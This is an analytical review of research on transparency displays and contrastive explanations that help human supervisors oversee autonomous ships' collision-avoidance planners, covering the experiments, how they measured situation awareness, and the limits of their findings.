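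The track extends 18 minutes ahead in three six-minute steps, so unlike the red line in the Norwegian experiment, it shows roughly when the ship will reach each point. Each step is as long as one vector, the line a radar draws from a ship to show where it will be after a set time. If the other ships' vectors also cover six minutes, the supervisor can see at a glance how all the ships' positions will compare six minutes from now. For the later steps, the supervisor has to extend the other ships' vectors by eye.

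Even this minimum display gives a navigator something to object to. The COLREGs call for course changes large enough for other ships to notice readily. Some navigators would think 12 degrees too little, and they can judge this without knowing the system's reasons.

The next version adds the system's analysis. The ship on a collision course turns red because its predicted CPA is below the system's minimum. Another ship turns orange because the system must allow for it during the manoeuvre. Labels next to the ships give their type and the kind of encounter, such as "MV" for motor vessel and "HO" for head-on. An indicator around the autonomous ship shows where it can manoeuvre within the next six minutes, and tables list details of the other ships and the factors the system used to choose a safe speed.

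With this layer, a supervisor can catch mistakes that might not be obvious from the track alone. Suppose the other ship is crossing from port, so the autonomous ship should stand on. If the system classifies the meeting as head-on, the autonomous ship will turn to starboard instead. On the simplest display, the supervisor sees an unexpected turn and has to guess the cause. The "HO" label shows that the system has classified the meeting as head-on, which the supervisor can check against the other ship's course.

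The fullest version shows what the system has detected. It marks every registered ship with a green circle and an initial classification, and the panel on the left adds the status of the sensors. In the analysis layer, a ship without a highlight could be one the system treats as unimportant or one it has not registered. The green circles show which is the case, so if a small fishing boat appears on the radar without one, the system has not registered it. If the boat does not appear on the radar either, the supervisor needs another source of information, such as a camera.

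### The experiment and its results

These illustrations show three displays, but the experiment compared four. The four differed in how much they showed of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data. The 34 navigators had to interpret this information in 16 traffic situations at two levels of complexity.

To prepare for the experiment, a navigator with five years of experience created 70 situations in a desktop simulator. These included crossing, head-on and overtaking encounters, as well as some with no risk of collision. Two other navigators then classified each situation and rated how realistic, complex and likely it was. The researchers used their answers to check whether each situation came across as intended.

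In low-complexity situations, the autonomous ship could turn in any direction to avoid a collision, while in high-complexity ones an obstacle such as a buoy ruled out some manoeuvres. In both, the ship was never in direct conflict with more than one other ship at a time. The Norwegian students had most trouble with plans that dealt with several ships at once, so the 34 navigators' results may not apply to encounters with several ships.

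Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues found that greater transparency improved situation awareness without increasing mental workload. However, the navigators took longer to understand the system's decisions and planned actions when the display showed its reasoning. Complex traffic reduced situation awareness, raised workload and lengthened comprehension time at all levels of transparency. The one exception was level 2 situation awareness (comprehension), where greater transparency cancelled out the effect of complex traffic, so navigators could still understand the system's reasoning.

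The way the researchers defined complexity may explain the exception. If a buoy prevents a turn to starboard, the system might slow down instead. A supervisor who sees only the new speed has to find the buoy and work out why it matters, whereas the indicator around the ship shows directly that the turn is unavailable. Complex situations give the supervisor more to work out, so a display that does some of this work can help more.

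However, comprehension took longer when the display showed the system's reasoning. It also took longer in complex traffic, whatever the display showed. The two delays probably add up, which would make navigators slowest when they read the reasoning in complex traffic, where it also improves their understanding most.

The paper's abstract gives the direction of these effects but not their size. The size matters because the Norwegian notice window is one to two minutes. Ten more seconds of reading would be a minor delay, but another minute would use up at least half of the window.

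### Why the extra information took time but not effort

Navigators needed more time to read the display but did not find the task more demanding. This may be because they had no time limit and could handle the extra information by working longer instead of harder. A supervisor whose ship is about to turn cannot do that, so the extra reading could increase workload or cause mistakes. Workload may also have risen slightly in the experiment, because a study of 34 people can easily miss a small increase.

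Some experiments in other fields found no delay. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) had people manage a group of uncrewed vehicles with help from a software agent, and neither workload nor response time rose with transparency. The difference may be due to the task. Someone choosing between two plans can stop reading as soon as one looks better, but the navigators had to interpret what the system showed them, so more information on the screen meant more work.

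If so, comprehension time is an imperfect guide to how quickly supervisors would intervene. A supervisor might take over well before fully understanding the plan, as the Norwegian student who intervened after 15 seconds may have done. Or they might understand it and then need another minute to check the traffic and find a better manoeuvre. The experiment shows that displaying the reasoning lengthens comprehension time, but not that it delays intervention.

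Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues warn developers to be careful when applying transparency to time-critical tasks. *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure* supports this warning. In its experiment on automated advice, people made worse decisions with 12 seconds to respond than with 25. A more transparent display improved accuracy but did not offset the time pressure.

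### Understanding a plan and judging it

The improvement in situation awareness is good news for designers, but its value depends on what the navigators had become more aware of. The researchers describe the level 2 result as better comprehension of the system's reasoning. If a display labels an encounter "HO", navigators can easily answer any question about how the system has classified it, so a better score shows that they can find the label and know what it means. Navigators need to be able to do this with any new display, but a supervisor also needs to notice when the label is wrong.

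The system's reasoning can also be easy to follow when it is wrong. Suppose the software detects two ships but misses a third, and displays a clear explanation of its plan based on those two. A supervisor who understands the explanation perfectly could get full marks on a test of how well they understand the system's reasoning while letting their ship turn towards the third vessel.

To test whether transparency helps supervisors avoid this, experimenters have to include bad plans and let people reject them. Under the experiment's published plan, participants would evaluate how understandable each situation was, and the situations excluded technical failures and bad weather. Neither the plan nor the abstract mentions deliberately flawed manoeuvres or a chance for the navigators to take over. The reported results cover awareness, workload and comprehension time, so they cannot be used to calculate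 sensitivity or specificity.

The navigators' task of interpreting the display was closest to what the earlier review called monitoring. The review found the least clear evidence for this kind of task, so the improvement in awareness adds new evidence. But the review's best evidence that transparency helps people accept good proposals and reject bad ones comes from drones and aircraft, not ships.

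Better situation awareness probably helps people perform better to some extent. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found a moderate positive association between situation awareness and task performance. But a moderate association is compatible with many cases in which people understand a situation and still make the wrong decision. It also does not show that a new display that raises awareness would improve performance by a corresponding amount, because skilled people may be better at both.

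The University of South-Eastern Norway's *Public defense* (2024), a summary of van de Merwe's thesis, goes further than the experiment and reports as a finding that transparency makes it easier for operators to decide whether they need to intervene. This is plausible, since a supervisor who knows what the system is planning can evaluate the plan. But easier decisions are not necessarily better, and a convincing account of a bad plan could make it easier to leave the system in control.

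In the 2023 talk, van de Merwe was more cautious and listed the choice between acceptance and intervention as an open challenge, along with how to know whether the human or the system performs better. Van de Merwe also pointed out that transparency has limited effect if the operator cannot control the system. For example, a supervisor who spots a missing green circle needs some way to tell the system about the boat, or at least to stop the turn.

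The layers suggest a way to extend the Norwegian group's proposed test, in which the system overlooks a ship. An experimenter could plant a different type of fault in each encounter, such as an unregistered boat, a crossing misclassified as head-on, or a turn that is too small. If the layers work as intended, showing what the system has detected should help supervisors catch the missed boat but make little difference to the other faults, and the conflict labels should help most with the misclassified crossing. If a fuller display instead made supervisors reject more plans of every kind, including good ones, it would be making them more cautious but no better at judging plans. Madsen and colleagues moved towards more realistic tests by testing their own transparency layers on a ship simulator with both students and licensed navigators.

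## Labels, diagrams and forecasts tested on a ship simulator

All seven students in the 56 runs wanted to play the encounter forward instead of judging the plan from a static red line. Madsen and colleagues added simulations of the encounter, labels and diagrams to their next display. They tested it on a ship simulator with nautical students and licensed navigators.

Koen van de Merwe was one of the co-authors, but the new layers were organized differently from those in the 34-navigator experiment, which followed the stages of the software's processing. Madsen (2024) based the new layers on Endsley's three levels of situation awareness, as described in *Human Centred Design in Autonomous Collision Avoidance*, a talk on the design work. Layers that follow the processing stages help a supervisor locate a fault in the software, whereas layers based on levels of awareness fill gaps in what the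 supervisor knows but may not show how the software arrived at the information.

The team used human-centred design, a process set out in an ISO standard. Designers study where and how people will use a product, specify what those people need, produce a design and evaluate it, and repeat the earlier steps until it meets the requirements. The team drew on its own earlier work on ferries and on *A state-of-the-art review of AI decision transparency for autonomous shipping*, a literature review in which Madsen and Kim (2024) argue that the operator should be able to follow the system's "thinking" and easily carry out an alternative.

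Madsen's slides include two manoeuvres that a supervisor would not expect from a simple reading of the COLREGs. In one, a ship gives way to a vessel on its port side, although that vessel would normally have to keep clear. In the other, a ship speeds up to pass ahead of a vessel on its starboard side. A forecast of the ships' paths might prepare a supervisor for these manoeuvres, but a label naming the applicable rule would not.

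### What each kind of layer can tell a supervisor

A label shows a fact, such as a ship's type or speed, next to the object it describes. Labels mainly support level 1 awareness, which is perceiving what is there. Zhang and colleagues describe a similar aid that draws a box around each detected obstacle.

A diagram can support level 2, understanding, by showing how the facts relate. Zhang and colleagues give two examples from other ship displays. One uses a ship's CPA and TCPA to grade risk in five colours, from no hazard to extreme danger. The other surrounds the ship with coloured sectors that show where it has room to manoeuvre. Both save the navigator a calculation but depend on the system having the right data.

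A simulation supports level 3, projection, by moving all the ships forward together. That would have helped the students who thought the red line passed ahead of two ships when it passed behind the first.

The weakness of a simulation is that its forecast usually shares the plan's assumptions. In the crossing at the beginning of this report, a 30-degree turn to starboard gives a CPA of 1.4 miles, assuming the other ship keeps going at 9 knots. If that ship slows to 5 knots just as the turn begins, the CPA falls to about half a mile, whereas the two ships would have passed nearly two miles apart if the autonomous ship had held its course. A simulation run before the turn would also assume 9 knots and show a comfortable passage.

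The supervisor can still catch the problem by comparing the forecast with the radar. After six minutes, the other ship will be 0.4 miles short of its predicted position. But to notice this, the supervisor must keep watching the real ship after seeing the reassuring simulation.

### Freezing the simulator to test awareness

Madsen and colleagues measured awareness with the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Endsley developed for aviation. The experimenter lists what a person doing the job needs to know and turns the list into questions. During the exercise, they freeze the simulator without warning and blank the screens and the view from the bridge. The participant answers the questions from memory, and the exercise resumes or ends. The experimenter compares the answers with the simulator's record of the situation at the freeze and calculates the share of correct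 answers at each level of awareness.

Maritime instructors use the same method. *Bridging the gap*, a 2024 article in the Nautical Institute's magazine *Seaways*, describes pausing training scenarios at predetermined intervals. Trainees should not be able to predict the pauses, or they will memorise the screen just before each one.

Here are three questions an experimenter could ask six minutes into the turn, after the other ship has slowed down. The last column shows how a supervisor who looked only at the old forecast would answer.

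| Level | Question | True answer | Answer from the old forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | How fast is the other ship going? | 5 knots | 9 knots |
| 2 | Has the turn resolved the conflict? | No | Yes |
| 3 | How close will the ships pass if both continue as they are? | About 0.5 miles | About 1.4 miles |

The answer key has to come from the simulator, not the collision avoidance system. If the key were the system's forecast, the supervisor in the last column would get full marks. When the forecast is accurate, the two keys are identical, so a high level 3 score may only mean that the participant remembered a number from the screen.

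The method can detect differences between bridge displays. *Comparison of Traditional and Integrated Bridge Design with SAGAT* tested 26 experienced mariners in a full bridge simulator. In reduced visibility, their awareness was significantly higher on a bridge with an integrated navigation system than on a traditional one. Displays probably matter most when operators can see little through the window, which is a reason to expect larger effects on a supervisor ashore, who has no window.

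Freezing the simulator for questions makes it hard to measure timing in the same run. Suppose the simulator freezes 40 seconds after the alert, the questions take three minutes, and the supervisor takes over 10 seconds after the restart. The simulator clock shows a takeover at 50 seconds, but the supervisor has had almost four minutes to think. The questions may also hint at what to check. A supervisor who could not give the other ship's speed will probably look it up when the screens come back on.

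Endsley found in tests with fighter pilots that such pauses did not affect how well they fought, but pauses may still affect the seconds before a takeover. To measure both understanding and timing, an experimenter can use separate runs for timing or end each run at the freeze.

Another option is the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), which leaves the displays on and measures how quickly people answer questions while they work. People can score well by knowing where to find information, which may make SPAM suitable for supervisors who don't need to memorise the screen. But answering questions still takes attention away from the traffic, so it can also delay a takeover.

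### Better forecasts, uneven awareness

Madsen and colleagues found that the layers did not improve all three levels of awareness equally. Among the takeaways in Madsen's talk are that level 3 awareness improved, that performance was better with transparency layers, and that the system's projection was the most important information. The slides don't link these points to a particular experiment, but the points fit this one, and together they suggest that the layers mainly helped with anticipating what would happen next.

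A simulation shows people where a ship will be, so they can improve at level 3 without improving at the levels below. This is a little odd if each level builds on the previous one, because people ordinarily predict a ship's position by noticing its course and speed and working out where they will take it.

A ceiling effect could also explain the result. Radar and ECDIS already show navigators where other ships are, so participants may have scored close to the maximum at level 1 without the layers, which would have left little room to improve. In that case, labels might still help navigators on a night watch even if they did not improve test scores.

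The forecast may have replaced some of the participants' own observation, which would be worrying. A supervisor who knows that the ships should pass 1.4 miles apart, but not how fast the other ship is going, is well informed as long as the forecast holds. If the other ship slows down, the supervisor lacks the speed information that would reveal the change.

To distinguish these explanations, experimenters would need to compare scores at each level with and without each layer. A high level 1 score that stays the same suggests a ceiling, while a drop when the simulation is on suggests that the simulation drew attention away from the traffic. Clutter could cause a similar drop, but then the score should also drop with a layer of labels that contains no forecast.

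### Holding back, or not looking

Madsen and colleagues also observed a tendency towards passive decision-making. This may be a problem, but their takeaways also include refraining from intervention when necessary, apparently as a benefit of good design. A supervisor who does not intervene while the ship carries out a good plan fits both descriptions.

The group had good reason to want fewer takeovers, because two unneeded ones led to close-quarters situations in the earlier runs with only the planned route. If a simulation had shown those students that the plan would work, they would have been justified in relying on it instead of taking over.

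Alternatively, the supervisor may scrutinize the plan less and accept it because the display looks finished and convincing. Zhang and colleagues warn that passive monitoring can leave operators "out of the loop", and they list confirmation bias among the reasons operators accept bad plans. Watching a simulation of the plan succeeding can easily create that bias.

The number of takeovers can't settle the matter. Imagine 200 encounters, half with bad plans and half with good ones. These invented figures show how the same fall in takeovers could come about in two ways:

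| Supervisor | Bad plans stopped (of 100) | Good plans interrupted (of 100) | Total takeovers | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without layers | 70 | 40 | 110 | 0.78 |
| With layers, justified reliance | 70 | 10 | 80 | 1.81 |
| With layers, general reluctance | 55 | 25 | 80 | 0.80 |

The last column comes from signal detection theory, which separates a person's ability to tell two things apart from their general readiness to respond. If *H* is the share of bad plans stopped, *F* is the share of good plans interrupted, and *z* converts a share into standard deviations on the normal curve, then

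$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

A higher *d′* means the supervisor is better at telling bad plans from good ones. In the second row, the layers more than double *d′*. In the third row, *d′* barely changes, so the supervisor has become less willing to intervene but no better at judging plans.

Even general reluctance to intervene can be reasonable. If the software produced 10 bad plans in 1,000 encounters, the reluctant supervisor would miss one or two more of them than before but interrupt about 150 fewer good plans. That trade-off could be sensible if the bad plans were merely clumsy, but terrible if they led to collisions.

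Scores for correct decisions also give little information about how people reached them. A supervisor who checks every ship and approves a good plan gets the same credit for a correct non-intervention as one who isn't paying attention. Eye tracking would show whether supervisors looked at the ships that mattered, and logs would show whether they opened the layers and for how long. Zhang and colleagues cite a study in which researchers recorded when, why and how operators switched to manual control, then interviewed them. To study passivity, experimenters would need to ask the same questions about the times when operators did nothing.

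A stronger test would make the forecast wrong partway through an encounter, for example by having the other ship slow down as described above. Supervisors who held back because they had checked the plan should notice that the ship is behind its predicted position and reconsider, while those who had stopped checking would let the turn continue. Running the same encounter without the simulation layer would show whether the layer helped supervisors notice the change or made it harder.

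The controls could also contribute to passivity. A supervisor may be able to accept a plan by doing nothing, whereas rejecting it can mean steering by hand through traffic they have only just seen. Madsen and Kim's call for alternatives that are easy to execute addresses this problem. If people intervened more often once they could choose another route with one click, some of the apparent passivity would have been reluctance to steer by hand. Requiring an explicit "accept" or "reject" would also help experimenters, because silence can mean either agreement or indecision.

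### What participants liked

Participants preferred the layers that supported level 3 awareness. This fits what navigators wanted in the earlier Norwegian and Swedish experiments, so designers should take this preference seriously.

In this study, participants seem to have liked what helped them, at least for projection. But the researchers could not have learned from a preference for forecasts that awareness had improved unevenly or that participants were becoming passive. People may like a simulation because it saves them from predicting the traffic themselves, but making those predictions is also how they would notice a mistake.

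Zhang and colleagues report an earlier complaint that most guidelines for improving trust and transparency are "unvalidated guidance" because they rest on subjective experience. They also find that explanations improve understanding more consistently than they improve trust, so a trust questionnaire may miss gains in understanding.

A recent Belgian survey shows that ratings can differ widely from decisions. For *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations*, Jirak and colleagues (2026) collected 66 complete responses from maritime professionals and students, about half of them captains or officers of the watch. Respondents looked at still images of an encounter and described what they would do. They then saw the images again with an "assistant", which gave its own decision and scores for how much speed and rudder had influenced that decision.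 One scenario was straightforward, while the other had four additional vessels, a fishing boat and a buoy nearby.

Respondents found the assistant's output easy to understand and viewed it with cautious favour. Their trust was about the same in both scenarios. However, they tended to disagree that they had changed what they intended to do after seeing the assistant (median 2 on a five-point scale).

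The assistant could still be useful. Respondents had little reason to change their minds, because its advice was never wrong and their own answers generally matched the expected ones. For the same reasons, the survey cannot show whether they would have noticed bad advice or followed it. Favourable ratings from respondents who already knew the answer mostly reflect how the assistant presented its advice.

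The ratings are also hard to reduce to one number. The eight questions about the assistant's output measured three separate things, whereas answers to the trust questionnaire were highly consistent with each other. Someone could find an explanation clear but not useful. An average satisfaction score would hide that difference, which designers need to know about when deciding which layers to keep.

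Respondents worried that the assistant could make officers passive. One feared that the officer of the watch "would stop thinking by himself", and another that junior officers would no longer learn to judge traffic. Someone else thought the assistant would give young officers confidence in making the safest decision. The same young officers could experience both effects. Confidence helps those who hesitate over a good plan but harms those who would otherwise have questioned a bad one, so experimenters who test both students and licensed navigators should compare how each group responds to flawed plans.

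A single simulator session could make a display look better than it is, because participants may like it more and check it more carefully than they will after a year of using it. Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026), in *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, caution that favourable ratings of their own display may partly reflect its novelty, which wears off. Operators may also check a display less carefully over time if the system keeps getting things right.

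## Explaining why one manoeuvre was chosen over another

A supervisor who objects to a plan usually has another one in mind. For example, they may have expected a turn to starboard when the system plans to turn to port or slow down. Labels, diagrams and forecasts can show what the system has detected and what will happen next, but the supervisor still has to guess why it didn't choose the manoeuvre that seemed obvious.

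Jose and colleagues, a Norwegian group that includes Madsen, designed a display to fill that gap. It gives contrastive explanations, which answer "Why this manoeuvre instead of that one?" rather than just "Why this manoeuvre?" The group took the idea from social science research suggesting that people who want a complex event explained usually have such a comparison in mind. The narrower question is also easier to answer, because the explanation only has to cover the differences between the two options, while a full account of a turn would have to cover all the traffic, the rules and the ship's route.

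In the Belgian survey, *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations*, the assistant's explanations were instead scores for how much speed and rudder had mattered. An officer can't learn from these scores why the ship should turn right rather than left. A contrastive explanation seems better suited to that question, although neither study compared the two kinds.

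### How the planner scores a manoeuvre

The explanations come from the numbers that the planner uses to make its choice. Jose and colleagues used an existing planner that tries out many candidate manoeuvres in simulation and picks the best. It creates each candidate by adding a constant offset to the course and speed the autopilot would otherwise follow, such as 30 degrees to starboard at the same speed. It then predicts how the ship and the other vessels will move, and gives the candidate a cost. If *S* is the situation, $\mathcal{T}$ the set of candidates and $\phi$ the cost, the planner chooses

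$$\tau^* = \arg\min_{\tau \in \mathcal{T}} \phi(S,\tau), \qquad \phi(S,\tau) = \sum_{f \in F} f(S,\tau)$$

In the second formula, the total is the sum of separate costs, of which this planner has seven. One is for the risk of colliding with other vessels, and two cover COLREGs compliance and transitions. Two penalise departures from the autopilot's speed and course, and the last two penalise changes from the planner's previous choice of speed and course, which should stop the ship from repeatedly switching between manoeuvres.

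The method depends on the planner's score being a sum of costs, each of which stands for something a navigator would recognise. A designer can therefore break down the total and see which costs led the planner to choose one manoeuvre over another. A planner whose score couldn't be broken down this way would need a different method of explanation.

The ship follows the winning candidate for five seconds before the planner runs again, so each explanation covers the next step rather than a long manoeuvre in several stages. The Norwegian students were confused by a route that went behind one ship and then to port to leave room for a second. This planner would produce that route as a series of separate decisions.

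### Fact, foil and sentence

In a contrastive explanation, the fact is the manoeuvre the planner chose, $\tau^*$, and the foil is the alternative, $\tau'$. The only costs that can appear in the explanation are those that are lower for the fact than for the foil:

$$F_{\text{exp}} = \{ f \in F \mid f(S,\tau^*) < f(S,\tau') \}$$

To keep the text short, Jose and colleagues use just one of them, the cost on which the fact improves most on the foil:

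$$f_{\text{exp}} = \arg\max_{f \in F_{\text{exp}}} \left[ f(S,\tau') - f(S,\tau^*) \right]$$

A cost of 0.80 means nothing to a navigator, so the software converts each cost into familiar terms. It expresses collision risk as the CPA, rule compliance as the number of a COLREGs rule, and departures from the route as a change in speed or course. It then inserts the result into a ready-made sentence.

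The display compares the chosen manoeuvre with two others at a time. One is always the original route, to explain why the ship should do anything at all. The other is an alternative of a particular kind, such as a port turn, a lower speed or a track closer to the original route. The software picks the candidate of that kind with the lowest total cost. This is sensible because it prevents the chosen manoeuvre from looking good merely by comparison with a bad alternative.

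For example, in the crossing described at the beginning of the report, the autonomous ship is heading north and plans a 30-degree turn to starboard to pass behind a ship coming from its right. The costs below are invented and cover only three of the seven components.

| Cost | Starboard turn (fact) | Original route (foil) | 30-degree port turn (foil) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision risk | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.02 |
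| Rule compliance | 0 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Course deviation | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Total | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

The starboard turn improves on the original route by 0.70 for collision risk and 0.20 for rule compliance. It does worse on course deviation, so that factor can't be used to explain the choice. Collision risk improves the most, so the explanation gives the passing distance. It might read, "The planned turn passes the other ship at 1.4 miles. The original route would pass it at 0.5 miles."

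The supervisor needs time to read the explanation before the ship turns, so the software simulates future traffic in five-second steps. It reruns the planner at each step until the planner would first depart from the autopilot's course or speed, then displays the explanation for that future decision. Because the explanation rests on predicted traffic, it may no longer apply if another ship alters course in the meantime and the planner chooses a different manoeuvre.

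### Reasons against the plan are left out

By definition, $F_{\text{exp}}$ contains only reasons that favour the chosen manoeuvre. Compared with the port turn, the largest saving is 0.50 on rule compliance, so the explanation might be, "The planned turn complies with Rule 15, but a port turn would not." Rule 15 is the crossing rule, and the port turn would pass ahead of the other ship. The statement is therefore true and probably gives the right reason for turning to starboard.

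But the port turn would have passed the other ship at 2.6 miles, nearly twice the distance of the planned starboard turn. The costs are invented, but this figure follows from the two ships' positions and speeds. The explanation omits the port turn's advantage in collision risk because it counts against the plan. A supervisor who has just read that the starboard turn increases the passing distance from 0.5 to 1.4 miles could easily conclude that it keeps the ships farthest apart of the three options.

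The method can also produce a favourable reason for any plan the planner prefers, so having such a reason is no evidence that the plan is good. If the fact has a lower total cost than the foil, at least one of its cost components must also be lower, and the method can cite that component as the reason.

The sentence also doesn't show how close the decision was. A manoeuvre could score 0.70 better on collision risk and 0.69 worse on everything else combined, and so be chosen by a margin of 0.01. The supervisor would read the same confidently worded comparison as in the example, where the margin was 0.75.

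Which reason ranks first depends partly on how the designer weights the costs. If the designer makes rule compliance count four times as much, the original route's cost for breaking the rules rises from 0.20 to 0.80. Avoiding that cost now saves more than the 0.70 saved on collision risk. The ship makes the same turn, but the explanation cites a rule instead of a distance.

One remedy would be to add a second sentence giving the biggest advantage of the rejected manoeuvre. For the port turn, it would be, "A port turn would pass at 2.6 miles instead of 1.4." The supervisor would then know what the system had given up, but would have more to read.

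### Explaining a plan that rests on a mistake

A contrastive explanation is faithful in the sense that it reports figures the planner used, but if those figures are wrong, the explanation is wrong too.

Suppose a small fishing boat lies on the new track three miles ahead, and the system has not registered it. Including the boat might raise the starboard turn's collision risk from 0.10 to 0.90. The turn's total would then be 1.05, and the port turn would have the lowest total of the three, at 0.67. Because the boat is missing from the calculation, the planner chooses the starboard turn. The supervisor reads that the turn passes the other ship at 1.4 miles, which is correct but does not reveal the risk from the fishing boat.

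Jose and colleagues' display also lists the vessels that the system has detected, so a supervisor could catch the mistake there, as with the green circles on the earlier radar display. But the explanation doesn't prompt supervisors to check the list, and the study could not test whether they would, because its simulations assumed that the system knew the exact position of every vessel.

Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) tested something similar with uncrewed military vehicles in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*. In two experiments, 73 and 88 students had to choose the better of two vehicles for a mission, based on fuel, travel time and how easily others could spot the vehicle. An automated aid recommended one, but it was wrong 20% of the time, either because it had overlooked a relevant factor, such as rain on the route, or because it had miscalculated the factor's effect.

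The simpler display showed how much weight the aid gave to each criterion. The fuller one added a graph showing how the aid had scored both vehicles and which factors it had included. When the aid left out rain, the rain symbol was missing from the graph but still visible on the map, so students could spot the omission by comparing the two.

The fuller display improved participants' acceptance of correct advice, which rose from 88% to 92% in the first experiment, but it did not make them significantly better at rejecting wrong advice in either experiment. In the first experiment, it also made them more willing to agree with the aid in general. Tatasciore and colleagues then pooled six experiments that used much the same task and found that fuller displays helped people tell good advice from bad, but the gain came from accepting more good advice rather than rejecting more bad advice.

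This is discouraging for contrastive explanations and for the remedy of adding a second sentence. The students' graph showed the criteria on which the rejected vehicle did better as well as those on which it did worse, yet they still accepted wrong advice. They were novices with at most 30 seconds per mission, so experienced officers might do better. But it would be unwise to assume that supervisors will find an omission just because the display lets them.

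### Sixteen decisions by four officers

Jose and colleagues tested their display with four mariners who held, or had held, management-level deck officer certificates. Each watched four videos of simulated encounters on a ferry route in calm conditions. The videos started before the planned manoeuvre, and the officers could pause and rewind them. They then wrote down whether they accepted or declined the plan. A session took 30 to 45 minutes.

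| Trial | Other vessels | Accepted | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | One | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | Two, both head-on | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | Two crossing, one with right of way | 3 | 1 |

The three officers who declined in trial 3 did so because they wanted to communicate with the other vessels and then choose a different manoeuvre, not because they found the explanation unclear. The manoeuvre they preferred broke a COLREGs rule, but officers sometimes settle an awkward meeting by radio, and a manoeuvre that would be alarming without warning can be reasonable once everyone has agreed to it.

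The planner could not negotiate with other ships. The alternative in its explanations, called the foil, must be one of its own candidates, all of which are changes of course or speed. It can therefore explain why it prefers a legal turn to an illegal one, but not when the other ships have agreed to the illegal one. The other vessels in the simulation also held a straight course whatever happened, so they could not have taken part in a negotiation.

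A clear explanation may even have made it easier to decline, by showing the officers that the planner prioritised the rule where they would have prioritised an agreement. That would be a success for the display, despite the lower acceptance rate. The one officer who accepted in trial 3 said that the comparison with an alternative had helped with that decision. The study had no answer key like the one the three experts provided for the 56 runs, so there is no way to judge who was right or to calculate sensitivity and specificity from the 16 decisions.

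Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues (2025) argue in *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight*, a review of 12 articles on overseeing automated systems, that transparency lets operators understand a system, but oversight also requires the authority and ability to intervene, reverse faulty decisions and adjust the system. They cite four questions that operators should be able to ask. Contrastive explanations address the first, "Why did the system perform action A instead of B?" The others are when the system fails or succeeds, when it can be trusted, and how the operator can correct its errors. Officers in trial 3 had a good answer to the first question but a poor one to the last, because they could only accept the plan or take over the ship.

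### What the officers thought of the explanations

After the four trials, the officers answered six questions on a scale from 0 to 10, where 5 was neutral. They rated the explanations as useful for supervising the system and for understanding its reasoning, and they liked having an alternative to compare with the plan. They were less sure that the explanations gave them enough information to decide whether to accept the plan. Jose and colleagues suggest this may be partly because the display lacked things navigators normally have, such as an ECDIS, radar plotting tools and a camera view.

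The paper concludes that explanations are highly valuable in encounters with several vessels but can add to the workload in simpler ones. The evidence for this contrast is thin. The officers gave their ratings once, at the end, so the ratings cannot show a difference between simple and complex trials, and the contrast rests on the officers' remarks. One officer had paid little attention to the explanations in the first trial because the trajectory was enough to understand the plan. Another said that explanations could be useful with multiple ships and could help reduce reaction times.

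The finding is still plausible. With only one other ship, operators can usually infer the reason for a manoeuvre from the planned track, as the Norwegian students did, so a sentence stating that reason only gives them more to read. Similarly, respondents in the Belgian survey were slightly more likely to say that the assistant had changed their plans in the busier scenario.

Another weakness of the conclusion about workload is that the researchers inferred greater workload from officers' answers about how explanations affected their ability to react quickly. People can be slower without having a greater workload, as the readers among the 34 navigators were.

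The study can't show how explanations affect reaction time. It wasn't designed to measure speed, and although the researchers reminded the officers that the situation was time-critical, the officers could stop the traffic while reading, so they were under no real pressure. The study also can't show that the explanations improved anything, because all four officers had them in all four trials. They might have made the same 16 decisions from the tracks and the list of vessels alone. The study was an early trial of a prototype, meant to collect reactions from four people, and it did that well.

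The explanations may have seemed less useful than they would on other vessels because the officers were supervising an 8-metre boat that could reach 34 knots and turn sharply. One officer pointed out that comparing manoeuvres should matter more on large ships, because their slow response gives each choice greater consequences. A loaded container ship may take several minutes to correct a poor turn that a small boat could easily undo.

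The researchers had picked the foils by hand for each encounter. One officer saw no need for alternatives with reduced speed, because ships rarely slow down to avoid each other. Others wanted alternatives with different CPA and TCPA values. Three of the four officers preferred to select the alternative themselves, and one suggested that the system propose a first option that the supervisor could replace.

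It makes sense to let the supervisor choose the foil (the alternative manoeuvre that the explanation compares with the chosen one), because only the supervisor knows which manoeuvre they had in mind. This would also improve the experiment, because a log of the requested foils would show what supervisors had expected the ship to do, which is otherwise hard to find out without interrupting them.

### Explanations on request

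If explanations help in some encounters and hinder in others, a display could offer them only when needed, an option Jose and colleagues recommend exploring. The wider field has moved in a similar direction. In *Understanding automation transparency and its adaptive design implications in safety–critical systems*, Saghafian, Vatn and colleagues analysed 14 empirical papers and found that the emphasis had shifted from displays that always show a lot towards displays that adapt to their users.

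There are two ways to do this. With adaptable transparency, the operator decides when to see more. With adaptive transparency, the system decides.

Tatasciore and colleagues' experiments directly tested the first. Besides using the simple and full displays, each student completed 50 missions in which they could choose between the two. The researchers expected choice to help because people who ask for information should be more inclined to read it carefully. Asking took little effort. In the second experiment, one click at any point in the mission brought up the extra information immediately.

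The students asked for the fuller display on only 41% of missions, averaged over both experiments. About one in five never asked for it, and one in ten always did. In the first experiment, they rated each mission's difficulty beforehand. The missions on which they asked for the display averaged 5.5 out of 10, compared with 3.9 for the rest. Higher stakes made no clear difference. Students asked on 40% of missions where a mistake would cost them more of their bonus and on 37% of the others.

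Letting the students choose when to see the full display did not make their decisions more accurate than either fixed display did. This result isn't decisive against explanations on request, because the full display itself brought little benefit in these two experiments, so choosing when to see it couldn't help much. The researchers also couldn't tell whether the students did better on the missions where they had asked for it, since those missions tended to be harder.

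An earlier experiment was more encouraging. In *Demand-Driven Transparency for Monitoring Intelligent Agents*, Vered, Howe and colleagues (2020) studied people working with software agents that proposed courses of action. As Tatasciore and colleagues summarise the results, participants who could request information did so on 68% of trials. They decided faster and reported more trust than participants who had to step through all the information in a fixed order. The faster decisions are unsurprising, since the first group could skip information, but it is useful to know that this group was also about as accurate.

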